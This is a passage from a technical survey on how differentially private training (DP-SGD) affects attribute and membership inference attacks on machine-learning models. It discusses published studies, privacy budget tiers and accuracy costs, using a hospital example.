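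To see how much their changes matter, Francis and Wagner ran 8,883 attacks on nine data sets weakly anonymised by swapping 20% of the values. In about a quarter of the attacks, the older method classified the data as safe while theirs classified them as at risk. Ignoring recall was enough to miss about 17% of the attacks. When they swapped 80% of the values, both methods classified the data as safe in every case.

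### What to report

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts to agree on how to measure leakage from synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The panel endorsed comparing an attack's success on members and non-members, but also wanted its absolute success rate considered. If an attack is correct for 40% of members and 10% of non-members, the gap is large, but a coin toss would be correct more often. The same 30-point gap is a serious problem when the rates are 90% and 60%.

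The panel also advised testing every record instead of choosing supposedly vulnerable people in advance, since that choice may miss those most at risk. Evaluators can still report the top 100 guesses, as long as the attack has scored everyone first. The experts agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, so developers should run the same tests on data produced with DP as on any other data. Two of the 13 experts were unsure about the ε statement, mainly because they thought "small" would be a fairer requirement than "close to zero".

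Unlike Jayaraman and Evans, the panel does not count accurate guesses about non-members as disclosure, and leaves them to "a broader ethical framework". A hospital that fully follows the panel's advice could therefore report very little leakage from a model that lets strangers guess who has diabetes. The hospital should also publish the comparison with imputation.

Both kinds of baseline now appear in work on synthetic data. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) treats each attribute in turn as the secret and compares the attack's success with a baseline learned from separate data that the attacker cannot use. In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compare members with non-members for a range of attacks and data generators. They conclude that attacks succeed mostly by exploiting population patterns, but their figures vary a lot between attributes.

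On their scale, always giving the most common answer for a yes/no attribute scores 50. Averaged over the generators, an attack on income scored 69.6 for members and 65.5 for non-members, so about four-fifths of its success above 50 came from population patterns. An attack on diabetes status in a health survey scored 60.7 for members and 53.6 for non-members, so about two-thirds of its success above 50 came from the person's own record. The difference may be partly because the generators learned from only 1,000 health records, compared with 10,000 for income. How much DP can protect an attribute depends on this split, so the hospital has to measure it for the attribute it wants to protect.

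## When DP-SGD reduces attribute leakage and when it does not

Whether DP-SGD's noise hides Alice's diabetes depends mostly on how many other records push the model the same way.

### One patient against a thousand

Take the training run from the first section, with 100,000 records, a 1% sampling rate, 10,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 4. Alice's record enters about 100 of the steps and contributes at most C to the gradient sum each time, or 100C in total. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 4C per step. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so over the whole run it comes to 400C, four times Alice's contribution. If m patients all push in the same direction at full strength, the ratio of their push to the noise is

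q · m · √T / σ = 0.01 · m · 100 / 4 = m / 4

For 20 patients the ratio is 5, and for 1,000 patients it is 250.

Real patients have less combined effect than this, because gradients usually shrink as the model learns and the gradients of patients without the condition point the other way. A subgroup of 18 carriers and 2 non-carriers therefore has at most the effect of 16 carriers. Even so, at this run's ε of about 1.26, the noise can reliably hide the combined effect of only a handful of people whose gradients all point the same way.

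DP-SGD therefore reduces attribute leakage most when almost nobody else shares Alice's value. If she is the only patient with a rare metabolic disorder, the model cannot learn to recognise it from other patients' records. It can reveal her diagnosis only by memorising her record, which clipping and noise limit. They also limit what the model can learn about the disorder, so it will probably perform poorly for patients who have it.

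Small training sets also leave more room for memorisation, which may be why the attack that inferred diabetes in the previous section's synthetic data tests relied mostly on people's own records. DP can reduce that kind of leakage, but it has much less effect when hundreds of patients share the same pattern.

### The warfarin study

An early study, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), tested DP against attribute inference on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. The model was a linear regression, trained on 2,644 patients, that predicted the dose from two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, and details such as age and weight. The attacker knows a patient's actual dose, some or all of the other details, and how common each gene variant is, and uses the attack from the first section that tries every possible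 value.

For VKORC1, the attack was right about 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time. Even a model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained to predict CYP2C9 from the same data did no better. The attack worked only for VKORC1, which had a usable link to the dose and the other fields, and the attacker got that link from the model.

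DP-SGD in its standard form did not exist yet, so Fredrikson and colleagues tried two other DP methods. They trained 100 models with each at five values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One method was the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the error function the regression minimises. At ε = 1 or below, the attack did no better on training patients than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat the 36% baseline by only 5 percentage points. At ε = 5, the attack again did measurably better on training patients. By ε = 20, it did almost as well as without DP.

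The other method published a noisy histogram of the data and trained the regression on that. It leaked more about VKORC1 at every ε, with an attack accuracy of up to 63%. Both methods offered the same formal guarantee, so a hospital could not have told from ε alone which one exposed the gene more.

Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated a 90-day clinical trial with patients drawn from 853 they had held out of training. One group started on a fixed dose of 10 mg, one on a dose based on the ordinary model, and one on a dose based on a private model. From the eighth day, all three followed the same adjustment rules. At ε = 5 and below, the private models generally led to more strokes, bleeding and deaths than the fixed dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. They began to improve on the fixed dose only at ε = 20, where they no longer protected the gene.

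*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up study a year later, complicates this apparent trade-off between patients' safety and their privacy. It uses the same data and attack but a different DP method, which limits each patient's influence by penalising large coefficients and then adds noise to the finished coefficients. The resulting models were nearly as accurate at ε = 0.1 as models trained without DP.

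The attack became more accurate as the models did. At ε = 0.2, the functional mechanism had a mean squared error of 22.57 and an attack accuracy of 35%, about the same as guessing. The new method had an error of 1.82 and an attack accuracy of 45%. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on patients outside the training data, so it was purely population inference. In another test, with ε fixed at 0.5, adding training data reduced the model's error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's accuracy from 36% to 40%.

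The 45% figure comes from a version whose settings were chosen using the training data, which breaks the differential privacy guarantee. A version whose settings were chosen without using that data had almost the same error and attack accuracy.

The attack failed in 2014 because the noise wiped out the relationship between gene and dose, which the model needed to be useful. A better DP method restored that relationship and the model's usefulness. If a private model predicts well because it has learned how an attribute affects the outcome, an attacker can use the model to infer the attribute from the outcome.

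*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a more favourable account of the same data. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the coefficients after training keeps the model's error satisfactory, and the paper's limit on inferring VKORC1 suggests that ε overstates the leakage. But this limit, like any that follows from DP, does not rule out the attack that Wu and colleagues ran on patients who had contributed no data.

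DP training can also make a model much less accurate without removing the pattern. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, the Texas network lost about a third of its accuracy under DP, but their attack on its neurons still worked.

### Groups that are more exposed than the average

In the warfarin study, the attacker started with little more than the frequency of each variant. An attacker with thousands of complete patient records could have learned the relationship between gene and dose without the model, which is the argument for treating attribute inference as mere imputation. Kabir and colleagues doubt that real attackers have such good data, and they tested that argument group by group.

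One test used a model trained to predict income from census records, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. Up to 1,000 people were sampled from each of 51 US states and territories so that the correlation between marital status and income rose in small steps from zero in the first group to 0.5 in the last. An attacker with only the model's confidence scores ranked the 51 groups by exposure. This ranking closely matched the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the attack. A ranking based on a separate sample of the general population was no better than chance.

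Targeting the most exposed 5% of people raised the accuracy of the two black-box attacks from 63% and 61% to 73% and 74%. The accuracy of imputation from well-matched data rose only from 65% to 67%. This test favours attacks that use the model, because Kabir and colleagues created the differences between states by sampling, and an outsider could learn them only from the model.

In a test on the Adult census data, the correlation between marital status and income varied naturally across occupations, from 0.17 to 0.55. The imputing attacker had data with the right overall correlation, 0.44, but the same correlation in every occupation. The black-box attacks beat this imputation in three of the five most exposed occupations. When the attacker's data matched the training data in every occupation, imputation did about as well as the black-box attacks in two of those three.

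Attribute inference may therefore be little more than imputation for the average person, or for an attacker with excellent data, but still be a real threat to a particular group. This is because the model gives the attacker a pattern for that group that the attacker's own data get wrong. The pattern comes from many people rather than from one person's record.

Kabir and colleagues did not test DP. By the arithmetic above, noise sized for one record would probably leave a pattern shared by several hundred people in one state largely intact. It could better protect the narrow groups that attackers target by combining attributes. On hospital data, combining attributes raised the black-box attacks' accuracy from about 67% on the most exposed 5% of patients to 100% on the most exposed 1%. The noise may hide the pattern in a group that small, depending on how many patients it contains.

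### Internal representations and later queries

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it produces an answer. The embedding often contains more information about the person than the answer does. DP-SGD adds noise during training, but not when the trained network processes a new patient's record. If the hospital runs Carol's record through the model next year and stores the embedding, the privacy guarantee does not cover Carol, because it applies only to people in the training data.

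*ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested attribute inference and three other attacks on small image classifiers, trained on four datasets with and without DP-SGD. On CelebA, the classifiers were trained to recognise heavy make-up, smiles and open mouths in photographs of faces, and the attribute inference attack targeted sex and whether the person was young. On UTKFace, the classifiers were trained to recognise race, and the attack targeted sex.

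The attacker trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from embeddings of photographs whose attributes they know. Liu and colleagues scored this attack on photographs that the target model had not trained on. They also tested model inversion, which here means reconstructing recognisable images of each class, and model stealing, which means training a copy of the model from its outputs. The table gives the results in per cent for attackers who have separate data from the same source as the training data.

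| | CelebA, no DP | CelebA, ε = 5.1 | CelebA, ε = 6.6 | UTKFace, no DP | UTKFace, ε = 7.8 | UTKFace, ε = 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (white-box), accuracy | 72.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Attribute inference, accuracy | 76.4 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Model inversion, recognisable images | 69.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 91.2 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
| Model stealing, agreement with the original | 80.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
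| The model's own accuracy | 70.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 81.8 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

DP-SGD reduced membership inference to guessing on both datasets, but it reduced attribute inference by only 1 to 7 percentage points. On CelebA, the attribute was more exposed at the smaller ε than at the larger one. Because the two settings differed in both clipping and noise, this does not mean that a larger ε protects attributes better, but it does show that ε is a poor predictor of this attack's success.

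On the other two datasets, which have no personal attributes to infer, the membership attack's success rate fell from 82% to 54% on photographs of animals and vehicles and from 58% to 50% on pictures of clothing. Model stealing became much less successful on the animals and vehicles, but the model's accuracy had also fallen from 52% to below 35%. On CelebA, the stolen copies matched the original model more closely. Liu and colleagues also found that models which memorise their training data are harder to copy, so DP-SGD may have made the CelebA model easier to steal by reducing memorisation.

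Other results in the study also suggest that the attribute attack depends little on memorisation. The attack's success had no clear relationship with how much a model overfitted and barely changed with longer training. In the models without DP, giving the attacker part of the real training data instead of separate data made little difference, with accuracies of 71.9% and 72.6% in one comparison.

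Anyone who has the photograph can usually see the person's sex without the embedding, so the result matters mainly for systems that share or store embeddings but keep the original images private. A hospital would be in this position if it sent embeddings of patient records to an outside company.

### When the attacker sees gradients

In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one computes gradients on its own records and sends them to a server, which updates the model. The server, or anyone intercepting the messages, may see gradients that users of the finished model would not.

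Suppose Alice's phone sends the exact gradient of her record. An attacker who knows her other fields can compute the gradient for "diabetes" and for "no diabetes" and check which one matches. The attack doesn't rely on patterns among other patients, so DP-SGD's noise can reduce the leak. With a noise multiplier of 4 and two equally likely values, an attacker who sees a single noisy gradient guesses correctly at most 60% of the time.

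The protection weakens as the attacker observes more of Alice's gradients. After 100 gradients that the attacker knows to be hers, the limit on the attacker's accuracy rises to 99% in the worst case, where the two possible gradients always point in opposite directions and both have the maximum length, C. If the diabetes field changes her gradient by only 0.2C, the limit after 100 gradients is 60%.

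The noise must also be added before the attacker sees the gradients. Ordinary DP-SGD adds it once, to the sum of the gradients, so it doesn't protect against a server that receives each gradient individually. Each person can add enough noise to protect their own contribution, but Capano and colleagues note that the error of a simple count then grows with the square root of the number of people, instead of staying constant. For 100,000 people, the error is roughly 300 times larger. Cryptography can avoid this increase by revealing only the total, so that each person needs to add only a small share of the noise.

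Averaging gradients over a batch does not help hide an attribute that everyone in the batch shares, such as sex at a clinic that treats only women. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) tests this case with an attacker who has 1,000 labelled records from the same population, computes gradients on batches of them, and trains a classifier to infer the attribute from a gradient.

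The attacks were scored by AUROC, the chance that an attack ranks a random case with the secret value above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With batches of 16 people from the Adult data, the attack inferred their sex with an AUROC of 0.999. Deleting the sex field from the records lowered this only to 0.992. On speech recordings, the attack scored 0.90 for the speaker's sex, which had almost no correlation with the emotion the model was learning to recognise. Black-box attacks need the secret to affect the model's output, but gradients can reveal it through its links with the other inputs. Larger batches made the attacks more successful, because individual differences average out while the effect of the shared value builds up.

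Li and colleagues then added DP-SGD to the Adult test without the sex field. They measured the attack's advantage over always guessing the more common sex, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without a defence, the advantage was 0.94. With DP-SGD, it fell to almost zero, even though the standard deviation of the noise was only a twentieth of the clipping bound, which gives an ε of 96.9 for each step.

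The first attack's AUROC of 0.30 was mostly due to a weakness in the attack, which compressed each gradient by keeping only the largest number in every small block. That score is well below guessing, so reversing the attack's ranking would have given 0.70. A second attacker used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and reached an advantage of 0.82 against the same noise.

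With 15 times as much noise, for an ε of 6.46 per step, the second attacker's advantage fell to 0.06, though an AUROC of 0.70 shows that some information still leaked. Li and colleagues tested five defences, and only DP-SGD could bring the advantage near zero against attackers who knew about the defence, but it made the model less useful. It took so much noise because DP-SGD sizes the noise for one record, and here 16 records in the batch carried the same secret.

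Li and colleagues also measured how much a record's noisy gradient leaks about one of its attributes. Their auditor designs a record to make the leak as large as possible, knows every other field, and must tell whether one attribute has changed. The theoretical ε for the whole record ranged from about 75 to 121 per step as they varied the noise, but the measured ε for one of the record's 14 attributes was only about 4 to 7. They take this as support for accepting a larger ε when the aim is to protect an attribute.

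That conclusion calls for caution because an ε of 4 still allows a 55-fold change in the odds after one step, and the measurement gives only a lower bound. If each estimate rests on 5,000 trials, the number used to check the method, it could hardly have come out much above 8, no matter how much the gradient leaked.

### Several records from one person

The first section showed that a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 6 for a patient with six admissions. For her diabetes status, it weakens further to ε = 12 if the software reports ε under add/remove adjacency, because changing that field in all six records takes six removals and six additions. With δ = 0, an informed attacker who initially estimates a 10% probability that she has diabetes could in principle raise that estimate above 99.9%, compared with at most 45% if she had only one record.

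The training run at the start of this section is a less extreme example. At full strength, one record has an effect a quarter the size of the noise, and six records that all push in the same direction have a combined effect 1.5 times the size of the noise. The true leak may be even smaller, because the records differ and the limit assumes the worst case.

Record-level DP-SGD gives weaker protection to attributes that appear in many of a patient's records. Diabetes, a gene variant or an ethnicity appears in every record a person has, so patients with the most records get the least protection for it. A broken wrist may appear in only one record, and the single-record guarantee still covers that. A hospital that quotes an ε should therefore say whether it covers one record or everything a patient contributed.

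### What to expect in each situation

| Situation | Expected effect of DP-SGD on attribute inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute goes with the label or other fields across many people | Little | Their gradients add up, and the noise is sized for one record |
| The attacker did not know this pattern beforehand | Little | The model still teaches the pattern, so its release can add a lot to what the attacker knows |
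| The attacker sees embeddings or activations | Little | They describe the input, whether or not the person was in the training data |
| The secret is in a query made after training | No guarantee | DP-SGD adds no noise to later queries |
| One person has k records | Weaker protection: about kε for their presence, and up to 2kε for a value in all k records | The stated ε covers adding or removing one record |
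| The value is rare or the model would otherwise memorise it | Large | The leak depends on one record's influence |
| Only a few people share the pattern | Large if ε is small enough for the group | The noise can hide their combined influence |
| The attacker sees one person's gradients | Useful if the noise is large and comes first, but weaker with each gradient seen | The noise blurs the difference between possible values |
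| The noise has ruined the model | Often large, but not certain | The pattern may have gone, along with the model's usefulness |

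## Choosing a privacy budget and what each tier does to attacks

Ponomareva and colleagues divide the possible values of ε into three tiers and encourage developers to aim for the lowest one they can reach.

### The three tiers

In tier 1, ε is at most 1, and the definition of DP alone guarantees strong privacy. Large models often lose so much accuracy at this level that it may be infeasible. Tier 2 goes up to ε = 10, a limit that comes from common practice rather than the definition. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" that gives reasonable anonymity for many purposes.

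Tier 3 covers any ε above 10. Ponomareva and colleagues still prefer a large ε to no differential privacy, partly because it can greatly reduce how much a model memorises. But they don't accept the guarantee alone as evidence that the data are anonymous. Developers in this tier may also need to test their model with attacks or remove sensitive data before training.

The tiers assume that ε covers everything one person contributed, so a hospital that reports ε = 1 per record is in tier 2 for a patient with six admissions. The tiers also assume add/remove adjacency, or a close variant that replaces a record with a blank one.

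Later guidance has kept the upper limit of 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, repeats the three tiers and calls the guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own. NIST's official advice is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, the guidelines warn that values above 10 may not protect people meaningfully, especially outliers, and treat the choice of ε as an open research question. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues instead that researchers already know enough to guide developers adequately.

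Expectations have also loosened over time. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) described ε = 2 as relatively large.

### The ceiling at each budget

The limits derived earlier give a ceiling on membership inference for any ε. The first three ceilings in the table use ε alone, with δ = 0. The last uses δ = 0.00001 and the full trade-off curve for a training run in which every step uses all the records.

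| ε | Highest accuracy, starting from even odds | Most members found at a 1% false positive rate | What a 10% suspicion can become | Highest accuracy, from the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 11% | 51% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 23% | 55% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20% | 69% | 64% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 84% |

On these figures, ε = 1 meaningfully limits an attacker but ε = 8 hardly does, although both tier 2 and common practice allow ε = 8. A post on the blog *Ted is writing things* makes the same point about ε = 7, under which an attacker's suspicion can grow from 10% to more than 99%. The post calls it surprising that real deployments so often use large values.

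The last column gives part of the answer. In this kind of run, the noise that gives an ε of 8 limits every attacker to 80%, which is still a lot of leakage but far from near-certainty.

These ceilings assume add/remove adjacency. If another patient's record would have replaced Alice's had she been left out, the ceiling at ε = 1 rises from 73.1% to 88%.

### What attacks have achieved

At large ε, measured attacks fall well short of the ceilings. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) attacks diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The attack gives the model slightly altered copies of a photograph and checks how closely the model's denoising leads back to the original. It also estimates how many training photographs resemble the original, which helps avoid false alarms.

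One study trained four versions of a model on 1,000 photographs of faces, one without DP and the others at ε = 1, 4 and 10. No person appeared in both the training photographs and the comparison set. Without DP, five attacks had AUROCs between 75.4% and 86.9%, where guessing scores 50%. With DP, all five scored between 48.1% and 52.9% at every budget. At a 1% false positive rate, the attacks found 10% to 22% of members without DP and at most 1.8% with it.

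The attacks did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, even though the ceiling on their accuracy rises from 73.1% to over 99.99%. Do and Alabi think that even the weakest of the three budgets reduced leakage below what a test of this size could detect. Another possibility is that the private models had learned very little from 1,000 noisy examples. A model that can't generate faces has little information about them to leak, and attack scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this from successful protection.

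That possibility matters more in a contest that NIST ran in 2025. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the contest. Four organisations each trained a network to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker, in the role of a dishonest central server, could query all four networks and knew which records one of the organisations had used. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to say which organisation had trained on it, if any. Random assignment is right about 26% of the time.

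De Carvalho Bertoli's attack succeeded 53% of the time without DP, 38% at ε = 200 and 25%, which is chance, at ε = 10. An ε of 200 is so far into tier 3 that the formal guarantee is worthless, yet it removed more than half of the attack's success above chance. In a separate simulation of the training, however, models at ε = 10 could barely predict seed colour.

### Why a large ε can stop a practical attack

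These results are consistent with earlier findings. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that an ε of one billion was enough to defeat an attack that extracts memorised secrets, and in 2022 that values of 8 and above worked well against the best membership attacks of the time. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why.

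DP protects Alice even if the attacker knows every other record and the dataset is the one that would expose her most. Lowy and colleagues consider an attacker who has a list of 2n people and knows only that the hospital picked n of them at random. To decide whether Alice is in the dataset, this attacker has to compare the algorithm's average behaviour over all the selections that include her with its average over all those that don't. The other records vary so much between selections that they hide most of her effect.

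A new parameter for this attacker works like ε but is usually smaller. In one simulation, an algorithm with a formal ε of about 28.5 chose a central point for six numbers. That ε was high largely because it also covers extreme datasets that could have been drawn but weren't. For the numbers actually drawn, ε was 5, even against an attacker who knew all but one of them. For the attacker who had only the list, the new parameter was 2.14, which limits that attacker's accuracy to 89%.

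The reduction is much larger for some populations. For them, an algorithm with ε = 7.5 protects against this attacker as well as one with ε = 0.1 would protect against an informed attacker, so the upper limit on the attacker's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 52.5%. Protection is best when everyone's data look alike, because one person's record then makes little difference. As the data become more spread out, somebody is more likely to be unusual enough to be noticed.

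DP-SGD has similar slack, although the algorithms in these simulations were much simpler and some of the datasets were tiny. Its noise is sized for a gradient of length C that points in a different direction from all the others, while a typical patient's gradient may be shorter and resemble many others. In addition, an outsider sees only the finished model, while the privacy accounting is done for an attacker who sees every training step.

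### Why this is not a guarantee

The protection described in the last few paragraphs depends on what the attacker doesn't know and hasn't thought of. Lowy and colleagues warn that an attacker's uncertainty can shrink as other data are released, and they don't recommend their parameter as a substitute for ε.

Better attacks can also find leakage that earlier ones missed. For one of the soybean organisations, de Carvalho Bertoli compared two attacks on 13 members and 103 non-members. The simple attack used only the model's error on each record. The combined attack fed that error and the outputs of seven classifiers into an eighth. Without DP, at a false positive rate of about 1%, the simple attack found 12 members and the combined attack found 6. At ε = 200, the simple attack found none, but the combined attack still found 4. A developer who had tested only the simple attack would have concluded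 that ε = 200 was safe. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but those four people would have been exposed. At ε = 10, neither attack found anyone.

Developers can also leak the data through something other than the model, such as counterfactual explanations. These tell a user what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, such as "with two fewer prescriptions, you would not be flagged as high-risk". In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a service with a DP model also returns counterfactual explanations. They used one dataset of brain signals and one of indoor Wi-Fi signals.

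| Attack accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals, predictions only | 26% | 27% | 38% | 57% |
| Brain signals, with explanations | 43% | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Wi-Fi signals, predictions only | 37% | 44% | 61% | 65% |
| Wi-Fi signals, with explanations | 48% | 70% | 74% | 70% |

Several of these scores are far below 50%, so they can be compared with each other but not with the ceilings. Explanations helped the attacker at every budget. On the brain signals, an attacker with explanations was right 79% of the time at ε = 3 and 77% against a model trained without DP, so the explanations cancelled out the protection.

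This is consistent with the DP guarantee, which never covered the explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained the model with DP but built the explainer from the same training data without it. If a hospital generated its explanations from the DP model alone, they would count as post-processing and ε would stay the same. An explainer that uses the patients' records must have its own share of the privacy budget.

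Some records are also much more exposed than the average. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, inserted records brought real leakage close to the theoretical limit, so leakage near the worst case can occur in practice. Anyone who relies on a large ε assumes that the data contains no such record and that no attacker knows enough to exploit it. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* calls it plausible but "far from certain" that large values protect people well in practice.

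### Attribute inference across budgets

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) ran membership and attribute attacks on the same models at budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 1,000. They trained each model, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, on 10,000 shopping records or 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. Their attribute attack is a version of the one from the first section that tries every possible value of the unknown attribute.

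For logistic regression on the photographs, using the simplest privacy accounting, the attribute inference advantage was 0.005 ± 0.007 at ε = 10 and 0.093 ± 0.002 at ε = 1,000. A membership inference attack based on small errors also had no significant advantage up to ε = 10, but its advantage reached 0.077 ± 0.003 at ε = 1,000.

The result at ε = 10 is weak evidence of how well DP protects attributes. That model had about 1% accuracy on a task with 100 possible answers, so it had learned nothing that could leak. The five attributes were also picked at random, and none was marked as private. For the photographs, each attribute was one of 50 numbers summarising an image. Attribute advantage also excludes population inference, so it would have stayed near zero even if the models had revealed everyone's attributes that way.

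Jayaraman and Evans also compared several privacy accountants. At the same ε, models trained with newer accountants, such as those based on Rényi DP, leaked more. A reader could easily conclude that the newer methods are less private.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, replied that the accountant cannot affect how much a given model leaks. A tighter accountant lets developers reach their chosen ε with less noise, so they add less, and this reduction causes the extra leakage. They repeated the membership experiment on the shopping records, this time comparing models by the amount of noise added. They allowed the attack to wrongly flag 5% of non-members as members.

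| Noise multiplier | ε, simplest accounting | ε, Rényi accounting | Members found | Most members any attack could find, from the Rényi ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 13.76 | 51.2 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 1 | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 10 | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 100 | 8.9% | almost 100% |

Each row has one noise level and one measured amount of leakage, but the model in the middle row falls in tier 1 under one accounting method and well into tier 3 under the other.

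Erlingsson and colleagues use attacks to find a lower bound on the true ε, whereas accountants compute an upper bound. For the model with a Rényi ε of 10, their formula gives a lower bound of only 0.04. Applying the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR directly to the rates in the table raises it to ln(7.8 / 5) ≈ 0.44. The gap between the two bounds is still wide, and the experiment can't show how much of it comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose upper bound.

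No such gap exists for population inference, because DP does not bound it at any ε. The attacks on embeddings and neurons described earlier still worked under DP, as did Cormode's classifier at ε = 0.01.

### From ε = 8 to ε = 1

Suppose the hospital has a model at ε = 8 and is considering ε = 1, with δ = 0.00001 in both cases and every record used in every step. Moving to ε = 1 would require about six times as much noise. The table shows the highest accuracy that an informed attacker could reach, starting from even odds.

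| What the attacker wants to know | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice's record was in the data | 80% | 55% |
| Whether her record says "diabetes", if changing that field can reverse a gradient of length C | 95% | 61% |
| The same, if changing that field moves her gradient by at most 0.2C | 57% | 51% |
| Whether she has diabetes, from patterns among other patients | No limit | No limit |

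The move gives strong protection against the worst membership attacks. It may not visibly reduce the success of current attacks, since those on the diffusion models already did no better than chance at ε = 10. The extra noise gives the hospital a limit on attack success that still holds if someone invents a better attack or obtains most of the other records. This limit is more valuable when the data include unusual patients or when membership itself reveals a diagnosis.

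How well a given ε protects against record-specific leakage about diabetes depends on how much the diabetes field changes the gradients. If the field can reverse them, ε = 8 offers very little protection and ε = 1 offers a good deal. If it barely changes them, ε = 8 may be enough, but the hospital would have to measure the change during training to find out.

The hospital can also choose ε by starting from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it decides that someone who estimates Alice's chance of diabetes at 10% should not be able to raise that estimate above 20% because of her record. The odds may then grow from 1/9 to at most 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so ε under substitute adjacency must be at most 0.81. Under add/remove adjacency, the hospital should aim for about 0.4, which is well inside tier 1.

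The extra noise does almost nothing to prevent population inference. If 1,000 patients all push the model in the same direction at full strength, their combined effect is about 1,670 times the size of the noise at ε = 8 and 270 times its size at ε = 1. If the hospital is worried that strangers will use the model to guess who has diabetes, lowering ε from 8 to 1 would make the model less accurate and probably leave those guesses about as good as before.

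## What DP-SGD costs in accuracy and training time

DP-SGD makes a model less accurate because it distorts the gradients by clipping them and then adds noise. It also needs more time and memory because it computes each record's gradient separately.

### Clipping and noise

Clipping can change the direction of a batch's average gradient. Suppose that for one parameter, nine ordinary patients in a batch each have a gradient of −0.5 and one unusual patient has a gradient of +9. The average is +0.45. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks the unusual patient's gradient to +1 and changes the average to −0.35, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction from the one the unclipped average would give. A larger C would reduce this distortion but increase the noise.

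For a model with d parameters and a batch size of L, the total length of the noise in the averaged gradient is about

σ · C · √d / L

With a million parameters, a noise multiplier σ = 1, a clipping norm C = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 1. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, which is also 1, and it reaches that length only if every clipped gradient has length C and points in the same direction. Increasing the batch to 10,000 reduces the length of the noise to about 0.1.

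Training can still work when the noise vector is as long as the signal, because the noise is spread over a million directions. The noise along the signal's direction has a standard deviation of 0.001 times the signal's length. Over many steps, the noise also partly cancels, while a consistent signal adds up.

However, larger batches weaken the privacy guarantee for a given σ, because each record enters a larger share of the steps. Suppose the hospital goes through its 100,000 records 100 times, which takes 10,000 steps with batches of 1,000, or 1,000 steps with batches of 10,000. By the central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues, the larger batches need a σ of about 2.5 to match the privacy that σ = 1 gives with the smaller ones. The noise then has a length of 0.25, which is still a quarter of its length with the smaller batches.

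### Accuracy at different budgets

In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) reran 11 published methods for training private image classifiers. Large batches combined with a high noise multiplier consistently worked best. They also trained the same networks 500 times with different random seeds to find out how much luck affects the results. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

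| Task | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), trained from scratch | 99.2 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), trained from scratch | 77.6 | 66.6 | 60.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on public images and fine-tuned with DP | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

A budget of ε = 1 reduces accuracy by 35 points in the second row and half a point in the third. Tightening the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1, the step the hospital considered in the previous section, reduces accuracy by 24 points without pretraining and 0.2 points with it.

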